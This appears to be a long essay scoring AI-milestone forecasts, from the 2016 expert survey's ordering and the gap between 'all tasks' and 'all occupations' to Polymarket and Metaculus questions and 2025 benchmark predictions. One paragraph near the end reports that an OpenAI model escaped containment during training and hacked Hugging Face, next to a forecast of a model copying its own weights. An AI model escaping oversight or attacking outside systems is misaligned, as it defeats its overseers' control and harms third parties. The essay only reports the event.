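Some of the verdicts are debatable, as Levermore says. Within days of publishing, he changed his verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining game moves, which raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. In his first table, Alexander accepts Levermore's ten arrivals and adds the history essay, which he dates to 2023. But in his later tables he marks the 3D video task and transcription as not yet achieved, which leaves nine arrivals.

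The wording of the Python task can also reasonably be read in two ways. The system was supposed to be given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. A language model trained on public code has already seen many sorting programs. Whether that breaks the rule depends on whether "given" covers training or only the request.

The Angry Birds task is to beat the best human players on new levels. The researchers expected machines to do this sooner than any other task except poker, and gave it a 90% chance of happening within six years. But hardly any lab has a reason to work on Angry Birds, so the task may have been feasible all along. It would still count as late under Levermore's test of public success.

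Each disagreement changes the concordance of the median forecasts a little:

| Verdicts used | Concordance |
|---|---|
| Levermore's ten arrivals | 0.61 |
| The same, plus the history essay | 0.63 |
| Alexander's later list of nine | 0.69 |
| Levermore's ten, without sorting and Python | 0.59 |
| Levermore's ten, plus Angry Birds as feasible | 0.67 |

None of these changes reduces the result to chance or makes it impressive, but the result from the ten-year probabilities is less stable than it looks. Respondents gave the history essay only a 25% chance of arriving within ten years, so counting it as an arrival lowers that concordance from 0.72 to 0.67.

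### What had arrived by December 2026?

Later arrivals add pairs among the remaining 22 tasks. They don't change the 220 pairs from February 2023, because the tasks that had arrived by then still came before those that hadn't. According to Alexander, the history essay came next, which brings the concordance to 0.62.

Another milestone that has since arrived is a two-legged robot that can beat the fastest human runners in a 5 km race through city streets. In 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing and only six finished (Mukherjee, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, 2026). In April 2026, a robot made by Honor won the race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, steering itself (Xinhua, *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing*, 2026). The human half-marathon record was 57:20. The robot averaged about 11:57 per 5 km, faster than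 the men's 5,000-metre track record of 12:35 that Joshua Cheptegei set in 2020, so a lab with that robot could clearly win a 5 km race.

The median forecast for the race was ten years from the middle of 2016, so the date was almost exactly right. The order may have been wrong, because the researchers expected laundry folding four and a half years before the race. In August 2026 another humanoid ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record, but a robot that fast can still be slower than a shop assistant at folding shirts. Popa (2026) reports in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* that people who build robots regard sprinting as the easy part of the problem.

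AI became good at mathematics much earlier than the researchers forecast. The Putnam task required matching the best human entrants in a competition for undergraduates, and the median forecast was 2051. In July 2026, models from two Chinese companies each got every question right at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. The Olympiad is a different contest, but AI has also solved much harder research problems, so the Putnam task counts here as feasible.

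The task of publishable theorems, with a median date of 2066, is less clear. It requires a machine to prove theorems worthy of top journals "routinely and autonomously", and to come up with the theorems as well. The evidence on the first part is strong:

- In June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems, as Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports.
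- OpenAI later released 722 papers with AI-made solutions to problems from across mathematics, according to The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math*.
- OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve one of the field's most famous problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

AI's autonomy in proving theorems remains doubtful. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes the dispute over how much the Navier–Stokes result owed to earlier human work, and solving a problem that people have already posed differs from choosing what to prove. The calculation below is therefore done twice, once counting the theorem milestone as reached and once counting it as not reached.

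That leaves 18 tasks, including laundry, LEGO, StarCraft, the two songs and the bestselling novel. Some have probably arrived, such as translating as well as an untrained bilingual person, but someone would have to judge each one against the full wording of the task. The calculation therefore treats all 18 as undecided and covers two extreme cases, one in which they are all still to come and one in which they all arrived after the history essay but before the race and the mathematics.

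| Status of the 18 open tasks | Theorems counted as arrived | Theorems counted as not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| All still to come | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| All arrived before the race and the mathematics | 0.67 | 0.67 |

(The race, the Putnam task and theorems, if they have arrived, came too close together to order among themselves, so those pairs are left out.)

The concordance for December 2026 is therefore between 0.53 and 0.67, and mathematics accounts for most of the width of that range. The researchers put the Putnam and the theorems after every other task. An open task adds a correct pair with the Putnam if it arrived before the Putnam, and a wrong pair if it is still to come. The same holds for the theorems, if that task has arrived.

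The researchers were off by about 25 years on the Putnam, and perhaps by 40 on theorems, but they could still have been mostly right that mathematics would come last. That depends on how many of the easier-sounding tasks machines managed first. The median forecast was 30 years for a bestselling novel and 50 for theorems, and Grace and colleagues found the same 20-year gap when they repeated the questions in 2023. If machines can now prove the theorems but can't yet write a bestseller, both surveys got the order of those two tasks wrong.

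### What the 2022 survey adds

A single survey with 32 tasks is weak evidence for any claim about forecasting skill. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) asked a similar population about similar milestones, including writing a bestselling novel, which could allow a second test. The most useful comparison is with the 2022 round of ESPAI, which reused the 2016 tasks word for word, even those that AI had already done.

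The most serious criticism of the 2016 result is based on the 2022 answers. Alexander points out that the respondents in 2022 predicted that AI was still years away from several tasks it had already done. Their median date for AI winning at poker was 2027, but a program called Pluribus had beaten champion players in 2019. They expected machines to group unseen images and write simple Python in 2025, but Alexander judges that machines had done both by 2021.

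It might have been a misunderstanding, since people may assume that a survey wouldn't ask about something that had already happened. But ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and the judges Alexander relied on thought it completed five more tasks. The median forecasts for those five had been four, five, five, nine and ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents were expressing how hard a task sounds instead of predicting a year. In his view, they give easy-sounding tasks about three years, medium ones five to ten, and very hard ones about fifty, whenever the survey takes place. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical median date moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if respondents had given the same number of years both times. If he is right, much of the accuracy of the 2016 dates was luck, because the medium-sounding tasks happened to arrive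 about six years after the survey.

This is a strong objection to the dates but a weaker one to the order. Someone who translates difficulty into years by habit will give dates that drift, but may still rank the tasks sensibly. Alexander does report a "truly abysmal" correlation of around 0.1 to 0.2 between the order the 2022 respondents expected and the order in which AI solved the tasks. He gives no figure for 2016, so we can't tell from his article whether the predicted order had become worse.

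Applying the same test to both surveys suggests that the ordering had not improved by 2022. With Levermore's verdicts, the 2022 medians put 104 of the 220 pairs in the right order and 52 in the wrong order, and tied on 64. That is a concordance of 0.62, against 0.61 for 2016. Many of the ties are again at a round number, this time five years.

The 2022 respondents had six more years of evidence than the 2016 respondents, and all ten of the tasks that Levermore counted as arrived were complete or at most months away when they answered, so they should have easily ranked those tasks first. But their order was only about as good as the 2016 order, and their dates were much less accurate. It seems that respondents' accuracy about dates can change a lot while their modest ability to rank the tasks stays roughly the same.

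## Why do experts expect all jobs to be automated decades after all tasks?

Researchers who answered the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) expect machines to outperform people at every task decades before machines can do every job. Jobs consist of tasks, so these forecasts nearly contradict each other. Because we can see this before the milestones arrive, it is a good test of how far to trust an order made by sorting answers to separate questions.

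The two milestones have similar definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as before, requires unaided machines to beat human workers at every task, on both quality and cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is "fully automatable", meaning that people could build machines to do it better and at lower cost than a human worker. Both definitions tell respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Grace and colleagues report these dates for a 50% chance:

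| Survey | HLMI (all tasks) | FAOL (all occupations) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL). The dates for a 10% chance, 2027 and 2037, were much closer together than the dates for a 50% chance.

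A fourth round followed in December 2024, with results posted in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but at least one forecast moved later. Todd gives the 2024 median for solving a long-unsolved mathematics problem as about 2054, about four years later than in 2023.

### Why the order makes little sense

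If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL can't arrive after HLMI. It could arrive earlier, because some tasks may not belong to any occupation. The chance of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI by that year. The combined answers break this rule, with later dates for FAOL than for HLMI at both the 10% and the 50% levels.

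Deciding what to do next and noticing when something has gone wrong are tasks too, since human workers do them as part of their jobs. The definition of FAOL even uses the word "task" for an occupation that machines carry out. Respondents may well have thought of a job as more than its separate tasks, but that doesn't make their answers consistent.

Two other orderings from 2023 look just as odd. The combined forecasts put the automation of a single job, AI researcher, later than HLMI. They also put solving the long-unsolved mathematics problem after HLMI, at 27 years compared with 24 for HLMI. Proving theorems fit for top journals came just before HLMI, at 22 years according to VentureBeat.

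The mathematics problem may be too hard for any human, so machines could beat human workers at everything humans can do and still fail to solve it. That can't explain a later forecast for "AI researcher", because people already do that job.

In the 2019 survey by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, human-level machine intelligence required machines to beat the typical paid worker at only about 90% of economically relevant tasks. The median date was 2060, the same as the 2022 ESPAI date for every task, even though the ESPAI threshold is higher. This may be a coincidence, since different people answered the two surveys, three years apart. It could also mean that many respondents react to the general idea of human-level AI and pay little attention to the exact threshold.

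### Nobody contradicted themselves

ESPAI randomly assigned each respondent to one question or the other, so no individual gave both dates, and the inconsistency is between two groups. Because the assignment was random, the groups should hold similar views on average, and with samples this large, chance can't explain a 69-year gap. Something about the questions must have produced it.

Combining the answers didn't create it either. Adamczewski published the median answers as respondents typed them in, before any curve-fitting, and the gap is already there in both question formats:

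| Question | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

These answers also give a minimum for how many researchers would have been inconsistent if asked each question separately. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, at least 85% of the HLMI group said 50 or less, and at least half of the FAOL group said 70 or more. If the groups are alike, at least 35% of researchers would have given both answers. So, allowing for sampling error, at least a third would have put FAOL twenty or more years after HLMI.

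That is still not the same as believing that FAOL will come later. Someone who saw the two definitions side by side might notice that their answers conflict and change one of them. We don't know which one they would change. If they moved FAOL earlier to match HLMI, the experts' considered view would be near 2047, but if they moved HLMI later to match FAOL, it would be in the next century.

The evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. Grace and colleagues average all respondents' probabilities for each year, so a minority who give very early dates can pull the start of the curve forward. This is why the published 10% dates for tasks and jobs are only ten years apart, while the median answers differ by 35 years.

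The averaged FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843, while the HLMI curve reaches it in 2110. Adamczewski found that opinion about FAOL was extremely polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents had probabilities near zero and another had probabilities near one. The 2116 date is therefore roughly when the two clusters average out to 50%, and fairly few respondents may have expected a date close to it.

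Much of the FAOL curve is also extrapolation. The respondents who gave probabilities were asked about no year after 2073, and the fitted curve has to approach 100% eventually, so it can't represent someone who thinks machines will never do certain jobs. This may partly explain why the FAOL date is so unstable. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier in a single year, while the HLMI date moved by 1 year and then 13 over the same periods.

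### What could produce the gap?

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the forecasts differ. There are at least five possible explanations, and the existing survey answers are evidence against some of them.

The easiest explanation to test is that only the HLMI question followed an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." People answering about FAOL could allow for wars, pandemics or a ban on AI.

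Disruption could explain the gap only if respondents thought it very likely. Their median answer for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was a 50% chance within 40 years if nothing goes badly wrong. If HLMI brings full automation of labor (FAOL) with it, the chance of FAOL within 50 years should be at least half the chance of avoiding disruption for the first 40. The median answer for FAOL within 50 years was 10%, which implies at most a 20% chance of avoiding disruption.

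The FAOL group can't have been that pessimistic, because they were also asked, without the clause, when machines could do the job of retail salesperson, and their median answer was a 90% chance within 50 years. The clause's effect is probably small, but giving the clause to a random half of the FAOL group would measure it properly.

Experts might also have considered adoption, despite the instruction to ignore it. "Full automation of labor" suggests an economy in which nobody works, while "high-level machine intelligence" suggests a machine. Sarma and colleagues, who made this mistake themselves, list "full automation" among the framings that change experts' answers.

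But adoption would also delay the automation of shop work, which respondents expected to be feasible fairly soon. They would have to have confused adoption with feasibility only on the final question. That confusion would also have to explain a gap of about half a century, during which employers mostly chose not to buy machines that were better and cheaper than their staff at everything. A future survey could test this explanation by giving FAOL a neutral name, or by asking respondents afterwards what they had assumed.

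A third possibility is that people think of mental work when they read "task" and of plumbers and nurses when they read "occupation". The gap would then reflect an expectation that robotics will lag far behind. Respondents' other answers don't fit this explanation well. They expected machines to fold laundry within ten years, and they put truck driving, a physical job, decades before AI research, which is mostly desk work. If physical work were the main obstacle, they should have put AI research first.

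Before dating FAOL, respondents had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and their choices offer a better test. If most of them picked manual trades, physical work would look like a stronger explanation. If they picked judges, priests or politicians, then many probably had in mind jobs that people will want a human to do, which the definition excludes.

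The explanation that best fits the rest of the data is that respondents read "task" narrowly. In everyday speech, a task is a defined piece of work that one person can give another with instructions, such as assembling a LEGO set. Most of the 39 tasks in the survey are of this kind. A job also includes responsibilities that nobody has written down. Several of the 39 tasks are parts of an AI researcher's job, including fine-tuning a language model and replicating a machine learning paper. Respondents expected machines to manage these well before they could replace the researcher, which is sensible because a researcher also has to choose what is worth doing.

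On this reading, HLMI means something like "everything of the sort that appears on the list". Its date should then fall near the hard end of the list, and it does, between the publishable theorems and the unsolved problem. The organisers could test this reading by telling a random half of the HLMI group that doing an entire job counts as a task. If that half's dates moved much closer to the FAOL dates, the narrow reading would explain much of the gap.

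The last possible explanation is the set of questions asked before FAOL. The FAOL group first estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last automated and estimated a date for that too. FAOL logically can't come before that occupation is automated. HLMI depends on the hardest task in the same way, but the HLMI question itself didn't prompt people to look for it. Someone who hasn't searched for the hardest case will probably picture a typical one and give an earlier date.

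If this is right, most respondents' FAOL dates should be the same as, or just after, the dates they gave for the last occupation. Anyone can check this in the anonymised responses, which AI Impacts has released. A more convincing test would be an experiment that drops the preliminary questions for half of the FAOL group and asks half of the HLMI group to name the last task that machines will master.

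The example tasks could have had the opposite effect, by making HLMI seem easy, but they can explain the gap only if they came at different points in the two versions of the questionnaire, because both the HLMI and FAOL groups saw them. Each task received around 250 estimates and each person answered four tasks, so roughly 2,400 people answered them, nearly everyone who answered about either HLMI or FAOL.

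Another question helps to separate these explanations because it connects the two ideas. Grace and colleagues asked people to suppose that HLMI had been achieved, and then to say how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans at all professions 2 years and 30 years later. The median answers were 10% and 60%. Being vastly better at every profession is a higher bar than FAOL, at least on quality, yet the typical respondent expected it within 30 years of HLMI, while answers to the separate questions put FAOL 69 years after HLMI. So the gap shrinks by more than half when people consider professions with HLMI already in mind.

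Some of the gap remains. An answer of 10% after two years is low if HLMI already includes every profession, although the word "vastly" may explain that. The remaining gap is about what one would expect if many people read "task" narrowly even when the question later mentions professions.

Answers to another question fit the HLMI forecast better than the FAOL forecast. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At that rate, the remaining distance would take a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This is only weak support for the earlier date, because a single area should reach human level before AI as a whole does.

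Together, the narrow reading and the search for the hardest job probably explain most of the gap. They would also reinforce each other, since someone who has just thought of the job that is hardest to automate is unlikely to be picturing a well-specified piece of work.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The dates depend on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities, as well as on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. In 2023, respondents asked for the years in which HLMI would reach set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities framing) put a 50% chance 17 years away. Those asked for the probability of HLMI by set years (the fixed-years framing) put it 34 years away. The fixed-years framing also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

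The effect also appears even for a concrete milestone. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. When the question instead asked when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier.

This framing effect distorts an order less than the difference between tasks and occupations does, because each respondent kept the same framing throughout. If a framing doubled the time to every date, it would cancel out of any comparison, like the shared speed in the earlier model. The raw answers suggest that it cancels only partly. Changing the framing doubles the typical time to a 10% chance of HLMI, from 5 years to 10, but raises it for FAOL only from 40 years to 50. The two framings can also produce different orders, as they did for the 2016 tasks, where probabilities gave a better ranking than years.

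Comparing a date from one framing with a date from the other could easily put milestones in the wrong order. The unsolved mathematics problem, at 27 years in the combined results, comes after HLMI if the HLMI date is from the fixed-probabilities framing, but before HLMI if the date is from the fixed-years framing.

### Should the two dates be pooled?

Adamczewski proposes treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combining the answers. He gives the two groups equal weight, fits curves that pass exactly through each person's three answers, and takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean. The result is a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The choice of curve barely affects these figures. Using the median instead of the mean affects them more, and he has very low confidence that this change is an improvement.

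He argues for pooling partly because of how people use the survey. Among the first 20 articles he found citing the 2023 results, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Those six did not tell readers that a nearly identical question produced a date 69 years later. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, acknowledged the same problem, describing her own headline figure as biased because it left out FAOL.

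For someone who needs a single date, the pooled figure of 2073 is fairer than the HLMI figure alone, but it doesn't describe either group well. When asked for years, 85% of the HLMI group gave a 50% date of 2073 or earlier, which is within 50 years of the survey. The FAOL group's median answer was 20 years later than 2073. If the two questions are about different events, the pooled date isn't an estimate for either one. If they are about the same event, averaging the answers works only if their biases are about equal and opposite, and there is no particular reason to think they are.

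Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable" rather than just divided. That seems right for opinion on the order of these two milestones. Nobody asked the researchers about the order, and they may not have formed a view without being asked.

### What this means for other orders

Nearly all the milestones in the survey are forecast to arrive much closer together than HLMI and FAOL. In 2023, 33 of the 39 tasks had a 50% date within ten years. A wording effect a tenth as large as the one between "task" and "occupation" would shift a date by about seven years, enough to rearrange most of that list. In the caption to their chart of all the milestones, Grace and colleagues caution that the questions about tasks, occupations and general human-level performance had different formats, which may have influenced the answers.

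Comparing occupations with each other, or tasks with each other, is safer. The same people estimated dates for all four occupations, answering identically worded questions one after another. They put truck drivers and shop staff well before surgeons and AI researchers, which is reasonable evidence of the order they expected. The questions about the 39 tasks at least shared a format and a definition of "feasible", although for most pairs of tasks, different people answered the two questions.

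The order "HLMI before AI researcher" has neither advantage. Taken literally, it means that machines will outperform people at everything, yet AI research will still need humans for years afterwards. Hardly anyone would defend this. One extra survey question could show the same people both definitions and ask which milestone will come first.

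## What do prediction platforms show about which milestone comes first?

Prediction platforms can provide forecasts of which milestone comes first through a direct ordering question, a conditional question, or a comparison of the median forecasts on two date questions. The platforms include Metaculus, Manifold (where markets use play money), and Polymarket (where people bet real money). A "Yes" share on Polymarket pays a dollar if the event happens, so people read its price as a probability.

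### Direct questions, and what happens if neither event occurs

Polymarket's best-known ordering markets used the release of the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI* as the reference event. The game took so long to arrive that "before GTA VI" became a joke. PolymarketScan's *What will happen before GTA VI?* counts eight such markets, with $18.4 million in total trading. More than half of that was on whether Jesus Christ would return first. According to Struct's *Will Jesus Christ return before GTA VI?*, that market would resolve to "Yes" if he returned first, "No" if the game came out first, and a 50-50 split if neither had happened by 31 July 2026.

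In February 2026 the price was 49%, which MEXC's *Polymarket Traders Give 49 Percent Odds Jesus Returns Before GTA 6* (2026) presented as the odds of the Second Coming. But the game was due on 19 November, months after the deadline, so traders expected a "Yes" share to pay 50 cents. With this rule, and ignoring the cost of tying up money,

price = P(A first, by the deadline) + ½ × P(neither by the deadline)

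If the first term is zero, a price of 49% means a 98% chance of neither. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that people who bet "No" in a plain market on whether Christ would return in 2025 gained 5.5%, which implies a "Yes" price of about 5%, far below 49%.

Another of the eight markets was about whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 before the game. OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Only some organisations had access that day, but Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's plan to include all paying ChatGPT users within days. The game came out eleven weeks later, on 19 November (Euronews, *'Grand Theft Auto VI' launches worldwide to near-perfect reviews*, 2026). Both releases missed the July deadline, so the market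 was a draw under the rule.

Other questions resolve to "No" if neither event happens, or the platform cancels them. The choice matters a lot. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that A comes first by the deadline, a 10% chance that B does, and a 60% chance of neither:

| If neither happens | Correct answer to "Will A come before B?" |
|---|---|
| Cancel the question | 75% |
| Resolve to "No" | 30% |
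| Split 50-50 | 60% |

A related problem arises when the reference event is unlikely, because the forecast may then show little except whether the other event will happen at all. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, a collection of forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, gives an 82% chance that AGI will come before room-temperature superconductors and an 84% chance that it will come before 2046. Someone who knew only the second number, and assumed without further thought that the superconductors wouldn't arrive, could have made about the same forecast as the first.

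The longest-running direct question about AI is Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), which concerns whether a computer copy of a human brain will be the first human-level digital intelligence. Its 434 forecasters give this a 1% chance. A similar question, Barnett's *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, stands at 3%. Both are clear forecasts of an order, but most people would have expected that order anyway.

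Nobody seems to have scored ordering questions about AI as a group, and the resolved ones provide weak evidence. On Manifold, 17 traders bet on whether an OpenAI model codenamed Spud would launch to the public before Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The public launch condition mattered because Anthropic had initially restricted Mythos to selected organisations. Accrue lists the market as resolved, with a price of 97%, but a price from the end of a market is little evidence of foresight because the answer may be obvious by then.

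A fair test would include every resolved question with some minimum number of forecasters and use the probability at a fixed early point, such as a month after the question opened. It would record which event came first, even if the market paid out differently, and exclude pairs whose order follows from their definitions. It would treat markets that share a reference event as a cluster, since a delay to one video game makes all eight events paired with it more likely to come first. The natural baseline is the order implied by date questions on the same platform on the same day. If that baseline got 70% of pairs right, it would take about 150 independent questions to show reliably that direct questions get 80% right. The platforms probably don't have that many about AI.

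### Conditional questions

A conditional question assumes that one event has happened (or hasn't) and asks about another. Metaculus has a series about the world five years after AGI. Forecasters give a 4.5% chance that mind uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, will have happened by then, and a 0.5% chance that it will happen before AGI. That leaves about 4% for the five years after AGI and more than 95% for later or never, so the forecasts cover the gap between the two milestones as well as their order.

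In the same series, the median forecast is that 39.7% of the relevant US population will be working five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. This suggests that forecasters expect AGI well before most human work disappears. However, only 28 people answered, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 17.7% to 55.6%.

If AGI never arrives, the condition is never met and nobody gets a score. Manifold usually refunds traders when a condition fails, so they have little reason to correct a bad price when the condition is unlikely to be met.

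Readers can also mistake a conditional question for an ordering question. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* put about 3% on brain emulation coming before any other kind of AGI, and about 1% on its coming first and by 2053. The market, however, assumes no AGI. If there is a 10% chance of no AGI by 2053, a 1% chance that emulation comes first and by 2053 is compatible with a conditional probability as high as 10%. The condition also selects unusual futures, in which whatever stopped AGI, such as a war or a ban, might have stopped brain research too.

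### Comparing two dates

Date questions better handle the possibility that neither event occurs, because forecasters can put some probability beyond the last available date. In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1.5% of its probability beyond 2200. An unlikely event gets a late and very uncertain date. Problems arise when someone compares the medians of two date questions.

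Two popular Metaculus questions seem well suited to this comparison. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the "weakly general" system must pass a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human), score at least 600 on the mathematics SAT, do well on a language test called the Winograd Challenge, and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The "general" system must pass a harder, two-hour Turing test with images and audio, according to Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It must also be able to assemble a model car. These definitions don't quite guarantee that the weakly general system comes first, because the general system doesn't have to play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

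The medians have moved by years, as successive readings from Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and Metaculus show:

| Reading | Weakly general AI | General AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.6 years |
| Mid-2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.6 years |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 years |

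The newest median for general AI, in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is 15 April 2030. The median was within days of that date in February 2025, then shifted to a date three years later before returning. Forecasters expected the weaker system first throughout. The expected order has been stable, but neither question has resolved, so we don't yet know whether it is right.

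The probability that the weaker system comes first depends on the spread of the two forecasts and how the dates are correlated, as well as on the medians. In the last row of the table, the middle half of the distribution runs from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. A rough calculation from these quartiles gives about a 73% chance that the weaker system comes first if the two dates are independent, and 100% if they move together perfectly.

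The forecast dates alone guarantee little more than a one-in-three chance that the weaker system arrives first. By November 2029, there is a 75% chance that the weaker system has arrived and about a 40% chance that the general one has, so the chance that only the weaker one has arrived must be at least about 35%. The real chance that the weaker system comes first is surely near the top of the possible range, because progress on the harder test nearly always helps with the easier one.

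Metaculus has one question on whether brain emulation will come before AGI and another on when emulation will arrive, so the two forecasts can be compared. On the date question, forecasters give full emulation a 25% chance by January 2042, while the AI Digest timeline puts the chance of AGI before 2042 at 81%. If the two were independent, the probability that emulation comes first would be at least 25% × 19%, or nearly 5%, but forecasters on the direct question put it at 1%. They may think that anyone who emulates a brain that early will have had AGI's help, although the definitions also differ slightly.

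Adding medians is no safer than comparing them, because long upper tails make the median of a sum later than the sum of the medians. On Metaculus, the median gap between weak AGI and superintelligence is 28.1 months. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, an absurd ten months before the median for general AI. The gap forecast has a long upper tail, with its middle half running from 8 to 117 months. Combining the full distributions as if they were independent gives superintelligence somewhat less than an even chance of arriving by November 2030, which puts its median after the one for general AI.

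Resolution rules can also change the order in which milestones appear to arrive. The weakly general question was still open in the second half of 2026, although OpenAI's agents had by then solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Few people in 2021 would have expected a machine to do that before meeting the question's criteria, which include getting 600 on the SAT. The question probably remained open because someone has to run the specified Turing test on a single system that also meets all the other criteria. Manifold's *Will six months or fewer elapse* avoids this problem by polling users every month on whether AGI and superintelligence exist, but it therefore measures the order in which people change their minds.

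### The AI Digest timeline since June 2026

AI Digest's timeline, last updated on 26 June 2026, lists 123 forecasts in date order. Most of the dates are deadlines chosen by the question writers, so the order of the list is not a predicted sequence. "Robots fold laundry for consumers" and "AI achieves breakthrough independently" both appear at January 2031 because both questions end then. The useful figures are the probabilities, which were 84% for the laundry and 76% for the breakthrough.

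Small differences between these probabilities mean little. The timeline lists an 80% chance of AGI before 2039 but a 78% chance before 2040, and the probability cannot fall as the deadline moves later.

Since June, progress in mathematics and computer security has been faster than the list forecast. The Navier–Stokes solution is a strong candidate for the independent breakthrough, more than four years before the deadline, though its debt to earlier human work is disputed. If laundry robots reach consumers later than this, forecasters had the two milestones in the wrong order. They also gave a 23% chance that Anthropic would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. OpenAI solved one in September, which shows that a question about one company was a poor measure of when people expected any AI to do so.

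Forecasters gave a 53% chance that AI would find vulnerabilities beyond the ability of elite human researchers by December 2028, and a 76% chance that it would match an average accountant at preparing taxes by January 2028. But in September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to cross its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This suggests that elite hacking was closer than the forecasts implied, though the threshold is a different test from the one in the forecast.

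Some events don't match any milestone on the timeline. For example, an OpenAI model escaped containment during training and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the AGI Era With Release of GPT-6 Astra*. The closest milestone was a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and running elsewhere, which had a forecast probability of 16% by March 2027.

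Five months is too short to score the forecasts properly, and early arrivals are easier to notice than late ones. A 76% chance by 2031 is also consistent with arrival in 2026. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* is easier to read as a ranking, because everything on it has the same deadline. But in June some of its prices were already too close to certainty to help much with ranking. Traders gave 99% to a score of at least 80% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and 96% to an AI time horizon (a measure of how long a task AI can complete) above 20 hours.

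### Did forecasters foresee relative progress in 2025?

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives a cleaner test, because the same people forecast several measures for the same date. AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents mainly through X and its newsletter, and they answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They were unusually bullish, with half expecting high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later compared the median forecasts with the results. The last column below divides the actual gain by the forecast gain, so a value above 1 means the measure rose faster than expected.

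| Measure | Starting value | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
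| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.27 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

The benchmark forecasts were very close, apart from Cybench, but they give little evidence of skill at predicting order. Four of the benchmarks are scored in percentages, so they can be compared in six pairs. Forecasters ranked the final scores correctly in five of those pairs, missing only that Cybench would score slightly higher than SWE-bench. Copying the ranking from the start of the survey would have produced the same single mistake.

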